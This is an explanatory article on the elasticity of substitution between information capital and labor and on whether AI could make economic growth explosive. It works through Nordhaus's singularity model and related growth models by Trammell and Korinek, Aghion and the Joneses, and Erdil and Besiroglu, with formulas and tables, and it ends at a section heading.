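# The elasticity of substitution between information capital and labor, and whether AI can make economic growth explosive

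## What the elasticity of substitution measures, and what counts as information capital

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another when their relative price changes. The economist John Hicks introduced it in 1932, and Joan Robinson arrived at the same idea independently a year later. Economists usually write it as σ (sigma) and have estimated it for many pairs of inputs, including skilled and unskilled workers, and capital and labor.

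The same number is central to a debate about artificial intelligence and economic growth. Technology has raised output per person in rich countries by roughly 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Computing has improved far faster. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012. He argued that whether progress in computing can speed up economic growth depends on how easily information inputs replace all other inputs. If σ between the two is above one, growth speeds up, perhaps enormously. If it is below one, better computers eventually stop mattering for growth, because production still needs labor, energy and materials.

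### The elasticity in words and as a formula

An insurance office might process claims with two inputs, clerks' hours and computing. It can handle the same number of claims with many clerks and little computing, or the other way round, and it picks the cheapest mix. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to clerks, the office shifts toward computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which its ratio of computing to clerks' hours rises while the number of claims stays the same. For example, σ is 2 if the ratio rises by 2 percent and 0.5 if it rises by half a percent.

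With X₁ and X₂ for the quantities of the two inputs and p₁ and p₂ for their prices, the definition is

σ = − d ln(X₁/X₂) / d ln(p₁/p₂), at constant output.

A small change in a natural logarithm (ln) is a proportional change, so the formula divides one percentage change by another. The minus sign makes σ positive because the quantity and price ratios move in opposite directions. Conversely, if the supply of computing relative to clerks rises by 1 percent, its relative price must fall by 1/σ percent for buyers to take up the extra.

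When computing gets cheaper, the office's spending on it rises relative to its wage bill if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one. At σ = 2, a 1 percent price cut leads the office to buy 2 percent more computing, so relative spending rises by about 1 percent. At σ = 0.5, the same price cut lowers relative spending by about half a percent. Economists call inputs gross substitutes when σ is above one and gross complements when it is below one. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) illustrates the two cases with consumer goods. Food and other goods are gross complements, and people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarcer. Factory goods and handmade goods are gross substitutes, and people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as they became plentiful.

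Two inputs can be gross substitutes and still make each other more productive. For example, a clerk with a better computer may handle more claims an hour, even in an office that is moving its budget from clerks to computers. This effect disappears only when the two inputs are perfect substitutes, so σ above one does not by itself imply falling wages.

### The CES function and its three reference cases

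Growth models need a formula for output, and most of this literature uses one in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. According to Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, it entered economics through a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. For capital K and labor L it reads

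Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, and a is the weight on capital, a number between zero and one. The exponent ρ is another way of expressing σ, and is negative when σ is below one, zero when σ equals one, and positive when σ is above one.

At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra units of one are useless without more of the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^a · L^(1−a), in which each input's share of income equals its exponent regardless of prices. As σ goes to infinity, the inputs become perfect substitutes, so output is a weighted sum of the two and a firm buys only the one that produces more per dollar.

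The differences between these cases are small while capital and labor stay near their present proportions, but very large when one grows much more than the other. In the table, labor stays at one unit, a is one half, and capital rises from one unit to 10 and then 100. Output starts at 1 in every row.

| σ | Output with 10 units of capital | Output with 100 units | Capital's share of income at 100 units |
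|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 3.6 | 16.7 | 72% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | 99% |

At σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much capital the economy has, because labor is the bottleneck. At σ = 1, output has no ceiling, but each tenfold rise in capital multiplies it by only about 3.2. At σ = 1.25, the first tenfold rise multiplies output by 3.6 and the second by 4.6, and the multiple for each further tenfold rise keeps climbing toward ten. Labor is no longer essential when σ is above one, because the formula gives some output even with no workers.

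Trammell and Korinek note that σ may not be constant. It may depend on how abundant capital is, or change over time for other reasons. This seriously limits any forecast, because economists can only measure σ near the mixes of inputs that firms have actually used, and a claim about an economy with a thousand times more computing per worker extrapolates far beyond those mixes.

### The share rule

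The table hints at a more general relation between prices and spending, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Let S be spending on input 1 divided by spending on input 2, so that S = (p₁X₁)/(p₂X₂). In logarithms,

ln S = ln(p₁/p₂) + ln(X₁/X₂).

Suppose the relative price of input 1 falls at a rate h each year. The first term on the right then falls at rate h. By the definition of σ, the second term rises at rate σh. Adding the two gives

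d ln S/dt = (σ − 1)h.

Suppose computing becomes 10 percent cheaper each year relative to all other inputs. With σ = 1.25, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else grows by 2.5 percent a year and doubles about every 28 years. With σ = 0.5, it shrinks by 5 percent a year and halves about every 14 years. If computing starts at 2 percent of all spending, its share after a century is about 20 percent with σ = 1.25 and just over 0.01 percent with σ = 0.5. With σ = 1, its share stays at 2 percent, even though computing is by then some 22,000 times cheaper.

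The sign of σ − 1 determines whether the spending ratio rises or falls, and the size of (σ − 1)h determines how fast. A σ of 1.05 is high enough for acceleration, but at the same 10 percent price fall the ratio would take about 139 years to double. Applying the rule also requires a precise estimate of σ. An estimate of 0.9 with a margin of error of 0.2 would be respectable in most of economics, but its range of 0.7 to 1.1 leaves open whether computing's share of spending will rise toward 100 percent or fall toward zero.

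The derivation assumes that only the relative price changes. If engineers find ways for machines to do work that used to require people, the weight a in the CES function rises, and capital's share can rise even though σ is below one. A rising share is therefore weak evidence about σ unless something rules out this kind of automation.

### Effective capital

Falling prices are one way to describe better computers. Growth models more often use another, which adds a term for technology to each input:

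Y = F(AK, BL).

F is any production function, such as the CES. A rise in A is capital-augmenting progress, meaning the economy produces as if it had more capital. The product AK is effective capital. If a firm replaces a thousand servers with a thousand that are twice as fast, K stays at a thousand, A doubles, and effective capital doubles. B does the same for labor. The two descriptions are closely linked, because if a server's price stays the same while its speed doubles, the price of a unit of effective capital halves.

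Official US statistics, however, adjust capital for quality, so much of the improvement in computers appears as a larger K with a falling price, and only the remainder would be included in A. Multiplying those adjusted figures by another term for faster chips would count the same progress twice.

Trammell and Korinek explain that when σ is below one, only a rising B can sustain growth in output per person over the long run. Growth in A cannot, because it only increases effective capital, AK, and once capital is abundant, more effective capital adds as little to output as more ordinary capital would.

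### Three meanings of a growth explosion

Writers on AI use the word "singularity" for at least three different outcomes, which Trammell and Korinek keep apart.

The mildest case is a growth rate that rises once and then stays constant, as when the Industrial Revolution lifted world growth from near zero to more than 2 percent a year. An economy that moved from 2 percent growth to a steady 10 percent would double every seven years instead of every 35. That would transform the world, but growth would not be explosive in the strict sense.

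Explosive growth means that the growth rate rises without limit, although output remains finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion. If growth begins at 2 percent a year and that rate rises by 5 percent a year, it reaches 7 percent after 25 years, 24 percent after 50 and almost 300 percent after a century.

A finite-time singularity, or Type II explosion, is stronger still: output becomes infinite at a definite date. This happens, for example, if the growth rate is proportional to the level of output. Starting again from 2 percent, output after t years is

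Y = Y₀/(1 − 0.02t),

where Y₀ is output at the start. After 25 years output has doubled and growth is 4 percent. After 49 years output is fifty times its starting level and growth is 100 percent. In year 50 the formula divides by zero. Yet for more than four decades this economy grows more slowly than the one in the Type I example, so early growth figures would be a poor guide to which of the two paths an economy was on.

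Infinite output and endless exponential growth are physically impossible. Trammell and Korinek treat the explosive cases as paths that an economy might resemble until land, energy or some other scarce input limits growth. Nordhaus uses a practical threshold, dating the singularity to when growth exceeds 20 percent a year. Elsewhere in the same paper, he also uses "singularity" for a case in which growth only rises to the rate of the fastest-improving industry and stays there.

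### What statisticians count as information capital

In this debate, information capital means computers, communications equipment and software, and in recent work also the computing that runs AI. National accounts have no category with that name. The closest is information and communication technology (ICT) assets, which the OECD's *Investment* defines as computer hardware, telecommunications equipment, and software and databases. ICT assets do not include buildings or research and development.

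The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP, adds data to the list of assets and classifies AI systems as software. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts gives AI a separate "of which" line in the asset list in its *Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group* (2024). According to statisticians at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), this line is meant to let countries distinguish AI from other programs where that is useful. The OECD does not expect enough countries to have figures on the new basis before about 2030, and there is still no standard definition of investment in AI.

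Researchers currently use broader categories. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), uses the US series for "information processing equipment and software", which combines computers and peripherals, other information processing equipment, and software. This series is an imperfect fit because AI spending is spread across equipment, semiconductors, software, research and IT services. The chips in a data center count as computer equipment, for example, while the data center itself counts as a building.

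Renting makes the fit worse, because a company that runs its AI on rented machines is buying a service, and the machines count as the cloud provider's capital. Carpinelli and colleagues note that even large AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic meet their computing needs this way. Any study that compares a firm's own computers with its payroll will therefore miss much of the computing the firm uses.

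The measured size of information capital also depends on what it includes. In Nordhaus's figures for 2012, information processing equipment and software made up 5.3 percent of US private fixed capital. Adding research and development, which his table on information capital also lists, raises the share to 8.9 percent.

### Which two inputs a given σ relates

A value of σ is hard to interpret without knowing which pair of inputs it describes, and writers on AI and growth use σ for several different pairs.

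The most familiar elasticity of substitution is the aggregate one, between all capital and all labor in the economy. It is the one at issue in Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a later version of their survey, where the central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. Nordhaus's production model instead uses the elasticity between information capital and a single conventional input that combines labor and all other capital. For consumers, he considers the elasticity between information goods and the other things they buy.

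Another elasticity, the task elasticity, measures how easily one task in production can substitute for another, whether people or machines perform them. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes production as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrices to invert.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks can be low even when capital and labor are perfect substitutes within one of them. Suppose each unit of a product needs one unit of coding and one unit of meeting clients. One unit of labor, split evenly, makes half a unit of output. If machines learn to code as well as people and become almost free, all the workers move to meeting clients and output doubles to one unit. It rises no further, however cheap the machines become. An estimate of σ would therefore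 be infinite if it measured substitution between machines and workers in coding, but zero if it measured substitution between the two tasks.

The aggregate capital–labor elasticity is also an unreliable proxy for the one Nordhaus needs. Information capital is a small part of the capital stock. Its share of yearly capital costs is larger, because computers go out of date quickly, but an estimate for all capital still mostly reflects buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery. That estimate could be well below one while σ for computing is above one, or the reverse. Adding computing as a third input does not solve the problem, because a standard CES function forces the same σ on every pair of inputs. To allow different values, economists have to nest one CES function inside another, and then decide whether to combine computing first with the other machines or with the workers.

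## The Nordhaus model: why runaway growth needs an elasticity above one

Nordhaus avoids the problem with a third input by using only two, information capital and the conventional input, which he calls labor for short. Only information capital improves, and it improves quickly. Firms can reinvest part of their output in more of it.

### Origins in Simon and Baumol

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science who was also an economist, wrote *The Shape of Automation* in 1965. He believed that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected no great acceleration in productivity. His analysis rested on a simple equation for the cost of one unit of output:

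w·a_L + (1 + r)·a_K = 1.

Here w is the wage, r is the interest rate, a_L and a_K are the amounts of labor and capital that a unit of output requires, and the price of output is 1. A useful invention lowers a_L or a_K, so a unit costs less than its price at the old wage and interest rate. Competition among firms then pushes up w, r or both until cost equals price again. The invention therefore cannot lower both the wage and the interest rate.

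Simon thought that the supply of capital would expand enough to keep r roughly constant. He also assumed that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant, and concluded that almost all the gains would go to workers. Nordhaus considers the constant-share assumption a mistake, because it rules out the case in which capital's share grows as machines improve.

The other source is the work of William Baumol, who studied the performing arts with William Bowen in the 1960s. Industries with slow productivity growth become more expensive relative to the rest of the economy. If buyers do not switch away from them, these industries take a rising share of spending and lower average growth. This is known as Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus points out that the effect reverses if buyers switch readily to whatever is getting cheaper, which he calls "Baumol's cost euphoria".

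### The supply side

The model has two equations:

Y = F(AK, L)

dK/dt = sY − δK.

The first equation is the production function with capital-augmenting progress, where AK is effective information capital. The technology term A grows at a fixed rate h, and labor L at a fixed rate n. In the second equation, people save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction δ of existing capital wears out each year.

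Writing g for a growth rate, the first equation implies

g_Y = α(h + g_K) + (1 − α)n.

Output growth is an average of the growth of the two inputs, weighted by α. This weight is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1 percent, and in competitive markets it equals capital's share of income. For a CES function,

α/(1 − α) = [a/(1 − a)] · (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ).

Effective capital per worker keeps rising because A does, so the long-run value of α depends on whether σ is below, equal to, or above one.

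**When σ is below one**, capital's share α falls toward zero, and output growth falls toward n. Output per person stops growing because the model leaves out any improvement in the conventional input.

**σ equal to one.** The share α stays constant. With a constant saving rate, capital eventually grows as fast as output, and setting g_K equal to g_Y gives

g_Y = n + αh/(1 − α).

If h is 10 percent and capital's share is 5 percent, progress in computing adds about half a percentage point to growth every year. With a share of 30 percent, it adds 4.3 points, but growth is steady in both cases.

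**σ above one.** The share α approaches one, and output approaches a constant multiple of effective capital, Y = cAK. Capital then grows at the rate scA − δ, so the growth rate of output approaches

g_Y = h + scA − δ.

The first term is the direct effect of better machines. The second comes from reinvesting a fixed fraction of output in new machines, each of which produces more than the last because A has risen. This term is proportional to A, so it grows exponentially and eventually exceeds any constant rate of depreciation.

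Suppose A rises by 10 percent a year, the saving rate is 20 percent, cA starts at 0.1 and machines never wear out. Output grows at 12 percent a year at first, 25 percent after 20 years, 50 percent after 30 and 119 percent after 40. As Robin Hanson observed in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* (2015), growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

Runaway growth requires both a rising A and capital accumulation. Growth would settle at the constant rate scA − δ if A stopped rising, and at h if firms could not add to their capital.

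*Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) describes Nordhaus's mechanism as extreme exponential growth. That understates it, because exponential growth has a constant rate, and here the rate itself grows exponentially. Growth is therefore explosive, but output stays finite at every date, so there is no finite-time singularity. In the example, output after 50 years is about a million billion times its starting level, which is implausibly large.

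The exact threshold for calling growth explosive matters little once growth has accelerated this much. Nordhaus uses 20 percent a year, while Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses 30 percent for the world economy. In the example, growth rises from 20 to 30 percent in seven years.

### The demand side

Nordhaus applies the same reasoning to what consumers buy. His second model has two goods, information and handicrafts, and σ now measures how readily consumers replace one with the other. Firms make both goods from a single input, whose supply grows at a rate set outside the model. Productivity rises at rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts, so information gets cheaper relative to handicrafts at the rate h₁ − h₂.

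Consumption per unit of that input grows at

θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two goods' shares of spending. The ratio θ₁/θ₂ grows at (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂), which is the share rule again. If σ is below one, handicrafts take over the budget and growth falls toward h₂. If σ is above one, information takes over and growth rises toward h₁.

Growth then stops rising, however high σ is. Information goods in this model are only consumed, not used to produce more information goods, so the model has no counterpart to the reinvestment term scA.

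The change is also slow. Nordhaus assumes that σ = 1.25, that the relative price of information goods falls 10 percent a year, and that their initial share of spending is 2 percent, roughly that of computers in 2000. After a decade the share is 2.6 percent, and consumption growth is 0.06 percentage points higher. At that pace information goods would reach half of all spending after about 156 years.

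### The simulation and its missing starting point

To check that the supply-side result was not a mistake or "a possibility for distant millennia", Nordhaus ran a simulation. He held labor constant, let A rise by 10 percent a year and set σ at 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded 200 percent a year, the top of his chart. It passed 20 percent when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent.

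The 70 years depend heavily on capital's share at the start, which Nordhaus does not state. The equations put a lower limit on it. In general, capital's share rises at the proportional rate

(1 − α) · ((σ − 1)/σ) · (h + g_K).

As long as capital grows no faster than output, (1 − α)(h + g_K) cannot exceed h. Capital's share of income therefore grows at a rate of at most ((σ − 1)/σ)h a year, or 2 percent of its current level when σ = 1.25 and h = 10 percent. To pass 80 percent by year 70, the share must start at about 20 percent or more, unless the simulated economy begins with an unusual burst of investment.

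That is far too high for information capital, which made up 5 to 9 percent of the US private capital stock in 2012. It fits capital of all kinds much better, since capital's share of US income was between 30 and 42 percent from 1948 to 2015 in Nordhaus's data. If capital's share starts at 30 percent, depreciation is 5 percent and capital initially grows by 3 percent a year, growth in the model reaches 20 percent in a little under 60 years. If capital's share starts at 5 percent, it takes at least 139 years to reach 80 percent.

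The simulation shows that σ = 1.25 can produce explosive growth within a lifetime if the improving input is already a large part of the economy. The simulation is not a forecast for computers. Nordhaus added in a 2017 revision that slower capital growth would greatly delay explosive growth.

### How long a rising share takes

The share rule gives a simpler estimate that needs no assumptions about saving. Suppose information capital earns 5 percent of income and its price relative to other inputs falls by 10 percent a year. Its income relative to that of all other inputs is 5/95, or about 0.053. At a share of 80 percent the ratio is 80/20, or 4, which is 76 times higher. The ratio grows at (σ − 1) × 10 percent a year, so the time required is

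ln(76) / [(σ − 1) × 0.1] = 43.3/(σ − 1) years.

| σ | Yearly growth of the income ratio | Years to a 50% share | Years to an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.5% | 589 | 866 |
| 1.25 | 2.5% | 118 | 173 |
| 2 | 10% | 29 | 43 |
| 4 | 30% | 10 | 14 |

All four values of σ are above one, so each eventually leads to explosive growth in Nordhaus's model. This would take less than 15 years with σ = 4 but more than 650 years with σ = 1.05. Knowing only that σ is above one is therefore little help in predicting whether anyone alive today would see explosive growth. A faster price fall shortens all four times in proportion, so at 20 percent a year the figures in the last column would be 433, 87, 22 and 7.

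These figures take the fall in price as given and assume that suppliers would provide any amount of information capital at the falling price. In Nordhaus's model, the supply depends on saving, and the price adjusts. The difference is large when σ is high, because buyers then absorb a growing supply with only a small price cut. A 10 percent yearly rise in A therefore lowers the relative price by much less than 10 percent at first. With A rising at that rate and capital growing no faster than output, an increase from 5 to 80 percent takes at least 55 years at σ = 2 and at least 37 at σ = 4. A high elasticity brings explosive growth quickly only if investment in information capital can also expand quickly.

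### The most that computing can add when σ is below one

Below one, the question is how much output rises before computing stops mattering. Suppose the quantity of other inputs is fixed, and set output and both inputs to 1 at the start. If effective information capital rises to k, the CES function gives

Y = [a·k^ρ + (1 − a)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight a is now information capital's initial share of income. Since ρ is negative, k^ρ shrinks toward zero as k grows, and output approaches a ceiling:

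Y_max = (1 − share)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With a share of 5 percent and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ceiling is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Unlimited free computing would therefore raise output by about 5 percent, which is less than three years of growth at 2 percent. At σ = 0.9, the exponent is −9 and the ceiling is about 59 percent above the starting level, which is about 23 years of growth at that rate.

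| σ | Highest possible output, starting share 5% | Highest possible output, starting share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 times the initial level | 1.4 times |
| 0.75 | 1.17 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.9 | 1.59 times | 25 times |
| 0.95 | 2.65 times | 877 times |

The right-hand column shows how much the potential rise in output depends on the starting share of the improving input. If AI made capital of every kind more productive, so that the starting share was 30 percent, output could rise 25-fold before growth ended, even with σ = 0.9.

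Output may also approach its ceiling very slowly. Nordhaus (2021) cites a Google estimate that quantum computing could make computation 100 million times faster or more, a gain equal to about four decades of recent progress. If effective information capital rose by a factor of 100 million, starting from a 5 percent share, output would rise by 49 percent at σ = 0.9 and by a factor of about 220 at σ = 1.25.

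The ceilings on output are somewhat too low for a real economy, because Nordhaus's second input includes ordinary capital, and a richer economy would build more of it. If ordinary capital earned a third of that input's income and grew in line with output, an economy where information capital initially earned 5 percent of income would see output rise in the long run by about 8 percent at σ = 0.5 and double at σ = 0.9.

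### Wages

Wages in the model rise even as labor's share of income vanishes. In a CES economy where workers earn what they add to output, the wage is

w = (1 − a)·(Y/L)^(1/σ).

With a constant workforce, wages therefore grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output. At σ = 1.25 they grow 80 percent as fast as output, and at σ = 4 they grow 25 percent as fast. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital ends up with almost all income, but wage growth still reaches 200 percent a year in year 80.

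This reassuring result depends on the model's assumptions. Its "wage" is the income of everything other than information capital, so part of the gain would go to owners of land and buildings. The model also assumes that progress only makes machines more effective, and that labor's role in the production function doesn't change. Trammell and Korinek find that if production is fully automated, wages may rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

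Nordhaus also considers an economy with both skilled and unskilled workers. If information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers, their wage falls along with the price of that capital, while skilled workers' wages rise sharply. He compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people prized for adding long columns of figures in their heads until mechanical calculators made their skill worthless.

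Conversely, computers might replace doctors, teachers and central bankers, leaving only the work of connecting and maintaining the machines. Nordhaus expects this case to produce much more equal wages, because skilled people can take unskilled jobs more easily than unskilled people can take skilled ones. A single σ between information and "labor" does not capture the difference between these outcomes.

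### Interest rates

Nordhaus wrote in 2015 that as growth accelerates, "the rate of return on capital and real interest rates fall to zero". He added that r > g (a return on capital above the economy's growth rate), which Thomas Piketty associates with growing inequality, "definitely will not hold". Neither statement follows from his model when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above one.

The return on a unit of capital is what it adds to output, minus depreciation:

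r = αY/K − δ.

When σ is above one, α approaches one and Y/K approaches cA, so the return approaches cA − δ. It rises without limit, for the same reason that growth does. Comparing it with the growth rate gives

r − g = (1 − s)cA − h.

Unless people save their entire income, this difference eventually becomes positive and keeps increasing. In the earlier example, with a saving rate of 20 percent and no depreciation, the return starts at 10 percent and growth at 12 percent. The return overtakes growth after about two years. After 30 years, the return is about 200 percent and growth is 50 percent.

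If progress takes the form of cheaper new machines, owners lose a fraction h of the value of their old machines each year. In the example, h stays at 10 percent while cA keeps rising, so cA soon far exceeds this loss.

Interest rates fall when σ is below one. As effective capital grows relative to labor, its return before depreciation falls toward zero. John Maynard Keynes described this outcome in the 1930s as the "euthanasia of the rentier", meaning that people could no longer live off the scarcity of capital. Nordhaus quotes the passage and attributes the outcome to an elasticity below one, but in his remark on interest rates he also applies Keynes's falling rates to an elasticity above one.

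The error does not affect the growth equations. It matters for anyone looking in financial markets for early signs of explosive growth, because in the model that sign would be rising real interest rates.

### The 2015, 2017 and 2021 versions

The supply-side equations, the simulation, the demand-side example and both remarks about interest rates come from the working paper of September 2015. The Cowles Foundation at Yale also issued that paper as discussion paper number 2021, which is easy to mistake for the year of Nordhaus's later article.

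In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus keeps the equations and the simulation but corrects the claim about demand. The 2015 paper allowed for a singularity arising from either demand or production. Nordhaus now states that unbounded growth can arise only from production, as the equations already implied. He repeats that interest rates fall to zero but drops the comment on r > g.

The final article appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in January 2021. Nordhaus's data and code for it include the workbook that he listed in the 2017 revision as the source of the simulation chart. The article estimates the fall in computing costs up to 2014, while the 2015 paper stopped at 2012. In the introduction, Nordhaus calls his conclusion that the singularity is not near "tentative" and offers his tests on US data as a way to get early warning if that changes.

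## When an elasticity above one is not enough, and when it is not needed

An elasticity above one does not guarantee explosive growth, or even lasting growth. Growth can die out if machines stop improving and people save too little, and a fixed supply of land can hold it to a constant rate. In other models, growth becomes explosive with an elasticity of one or less, because machines take over more and more tasks or because they speed up research.

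### The saving threshold

Suppose the technology term A never changes, so growth can come only from adding capital. This is Robert Solow's 1956 growth model with a CES production function. Capital grows at the rate s·(Y/K) − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. As capital accumulates, there are fewer workers per machine, and output per unit of capital, Y/K, falls. If σ is one or less, Y/K falls toward zero. Eventually, saving only replaces worn-out machines and equips new workers, and output per worker stops growing.

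If σ is above one, Y/K stops falling at a floor. Let v be today's value of Y/K and α capital's share of income today. The CES function then gives

Y/K → v·α^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Output per worker grows forever only if saving at this floor exceeds depreciation plus the growth of the workforce, n:

s·v·α^(σ/(σ − 1)) > δ + n.

Solow's paper already contained an example with σ = 2. John Pitchford treated other values in 1960, and Olivier de La Grandville returned to the threshold in 1989. Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the elasticity needed for growth from capital alone can lie anywhere between one and infinity, depending on the other parameters.

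The threshold is high for typical parameter values. The table below assumes that capital is worth three years of output and earns a third of income, with 5 percent depreciation and a constant workforce. The middle column gives the saving rate needed for lasting growth at today's productivity. The last column keeps saving at 25 percent and shows how much more productive capital would have to become.

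| σ | Saving rate needed | Rise in A needed if saving is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | More than all income | 146-fold |
| 2 | More than all income | 5.4-fold |
| 4 | 65% | 2.6-fold |
| Infinite | 45% | 1.8-fold |

At σ = 2 and a saving rate of 25 percent, output levels off about 37 percent above where it started. At that saving rate, even perfect substitution would not produce lasting growth. If capital became twice as productive, any σ above 11.4 would be enough. If it became ten times as productive, any σ above 1.64 would be enough.

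Above the threshold, growth falls toward a steady long-run rate. With σ = 2 and a one-time tenfold rise in A, capital grows by about 20 percent a year at first, then more and more slowly, toward 4.3 percent. If A instead rises by 10 percent every year, as in Nordhaus's simulation, it passes the 146-fold mark after about 50 years, so the threshold only delays explosive growth in that case.

In the case of perfect substitutes, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is constant, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If A rises, the stock might double in one year and triple in the next.

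A similar threshold appears in an economy of many industries that buy one another's products. Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, work through a case with two industries, each using labor and the other's output. When σ is above one, a finite rise in productivity can drive both prices to zero relative to wages, because the industries can then supply each other with almost no labor. In one example, σ is 1.5 and the product of the two industries' cost shares for each other's goods is 0.6, and prices reach zero once productivity in both industries has risen by two-thirds. With σ equal to one, no finite rise in productivity would bring prices to zero.

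Steady growth can still be very fast. In Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, AI systems do the work of people, technology is constant, and the economy invests in both AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

$150,000 · s^(10/7).

The paper estimates that cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough. Growth in this model is proportional to the cost raised to the power −0.7, so if an AI worker cost $150,000, growth would be about 6 percent before depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth above 30 percent explosive. Growth in this model is not explosive in the stricter sense, because its rate stays constant.

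### Land and other inputs in fixed supply

Machines might replace workers without replacing land, which Nordhaus combines with labor. Trammell and Korinek therefore add land as a separate input:

Y = A·F(K, L)^ᾱ · T^(1−ᾱ).

T is a fixed quantity of land, and A now represents general progress that raises the output of all inputs together. The exponent ᾱ is the combined income share of capital and labor, and the rest goes to land. The elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is one.

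Once machines can replace workers, F grows in line with capital, and in the long run capital grows in line with output. Output growth is then g_A from better technology plus ᾱ times itself from more capital, so

g_Y = g_A + ᾱ·g_Y, and therefore g_Y = g_A/(1 − ᾱ).

This growth rate is constant, even if capital and labor are perfect substitutes and technology improves forever. Trammell and Korinek put land's share at 5 percent, which makes long-run growth 20 times g_A. Before automation, with a capital share of 33 percent, it was 1.5 times g_A. If g_A is 1 percent a year, automation raises growth from 1.5 to 20 percent a year. If progress instead made all capital 10 percent more effective each year, as in Nordhaus's simulation, growth would settle at 190 percent a year.

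The economy may take a long time to get there. With g_A at 1 percent, depreciation at 5 percent and capital growing by 3 percent a year when automation begins, output growth needs about 86 years to reach 10 percent. A land share of 5 percent allows a large increase in growth, but growth rises slowly because the economy can add to nearly all its inputs and returns to capital barely change from one decade to the next.

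The outcome is worse if land and the other inputs are gross complements. Land's share of income then rises toward one, and output hits a ceiling unless people learn to use land more effectively. If land starts with 5 percent of income, the ceiling is 20 times initial output with an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.7 times with an elasticity of 0.25.

Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a ceiling is near. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, with no clear upward trend, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs also tend to be well below one over short periods and higher over long ones. But a small income share today is weak evidence that resources will not become a bottleneck later, because if the elasticity is below one, the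 share will grow once other inputs become abundant.

### Substitutes within tasks, complements between them

The models so far treat capital and labor as two inputs with one σ between them. Task models start from the tasks that production requires. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, people can do every task and machines can do some. A machine is a perfect substitute for a person in any task it can do. The tasks are gross complements, which means the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. In this part of the section, σ refers to that elasticity.

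Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do. If capital is plentiful, it is efficient to spread it evenly over those tasks and leave people the rest. Each automated task gets K/b units of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − b) units of labor. Output is

Y = [b·(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)·(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

For a fixed b, this is a CES function of capital and labor whose aggregate elasticity equals the task elasticity. Machines replace people perfectly in every task they can do, yet the aggregate elasticity is below one. As capital grows without limit, output approaches

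Y_max = L·(1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the workers could produce with no machines.

| Tasks that machines can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

If machines can do every task, the ceiling disappears. Each task receives the same amount of work from machines and people combined, so output is K + L. When capital is abundant, output is roughly proportional to capital, whatever the task elasticity. The aggregate elasticity is below one until machines can do the last task, and then it becomes infinite. An economist could not have predicted this change from earlier measurements of the aggregate elasticity, even a century of perfect ones.

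The task elasticity still affects how productive the machines are overall. Suppose they do 99 percent of tasks at 100 units of work per machine and the other 1 percent at only 0.01 units. With σ = 0.5, output per machine is about 25, a quarter of what it would be if the machines did every task at 100 units. The 1 percent of tasks that machines do badly take up half of all capital. They lower the growth rate, but capital can still grow without a matching rise in labor.

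### Between partial and full automation

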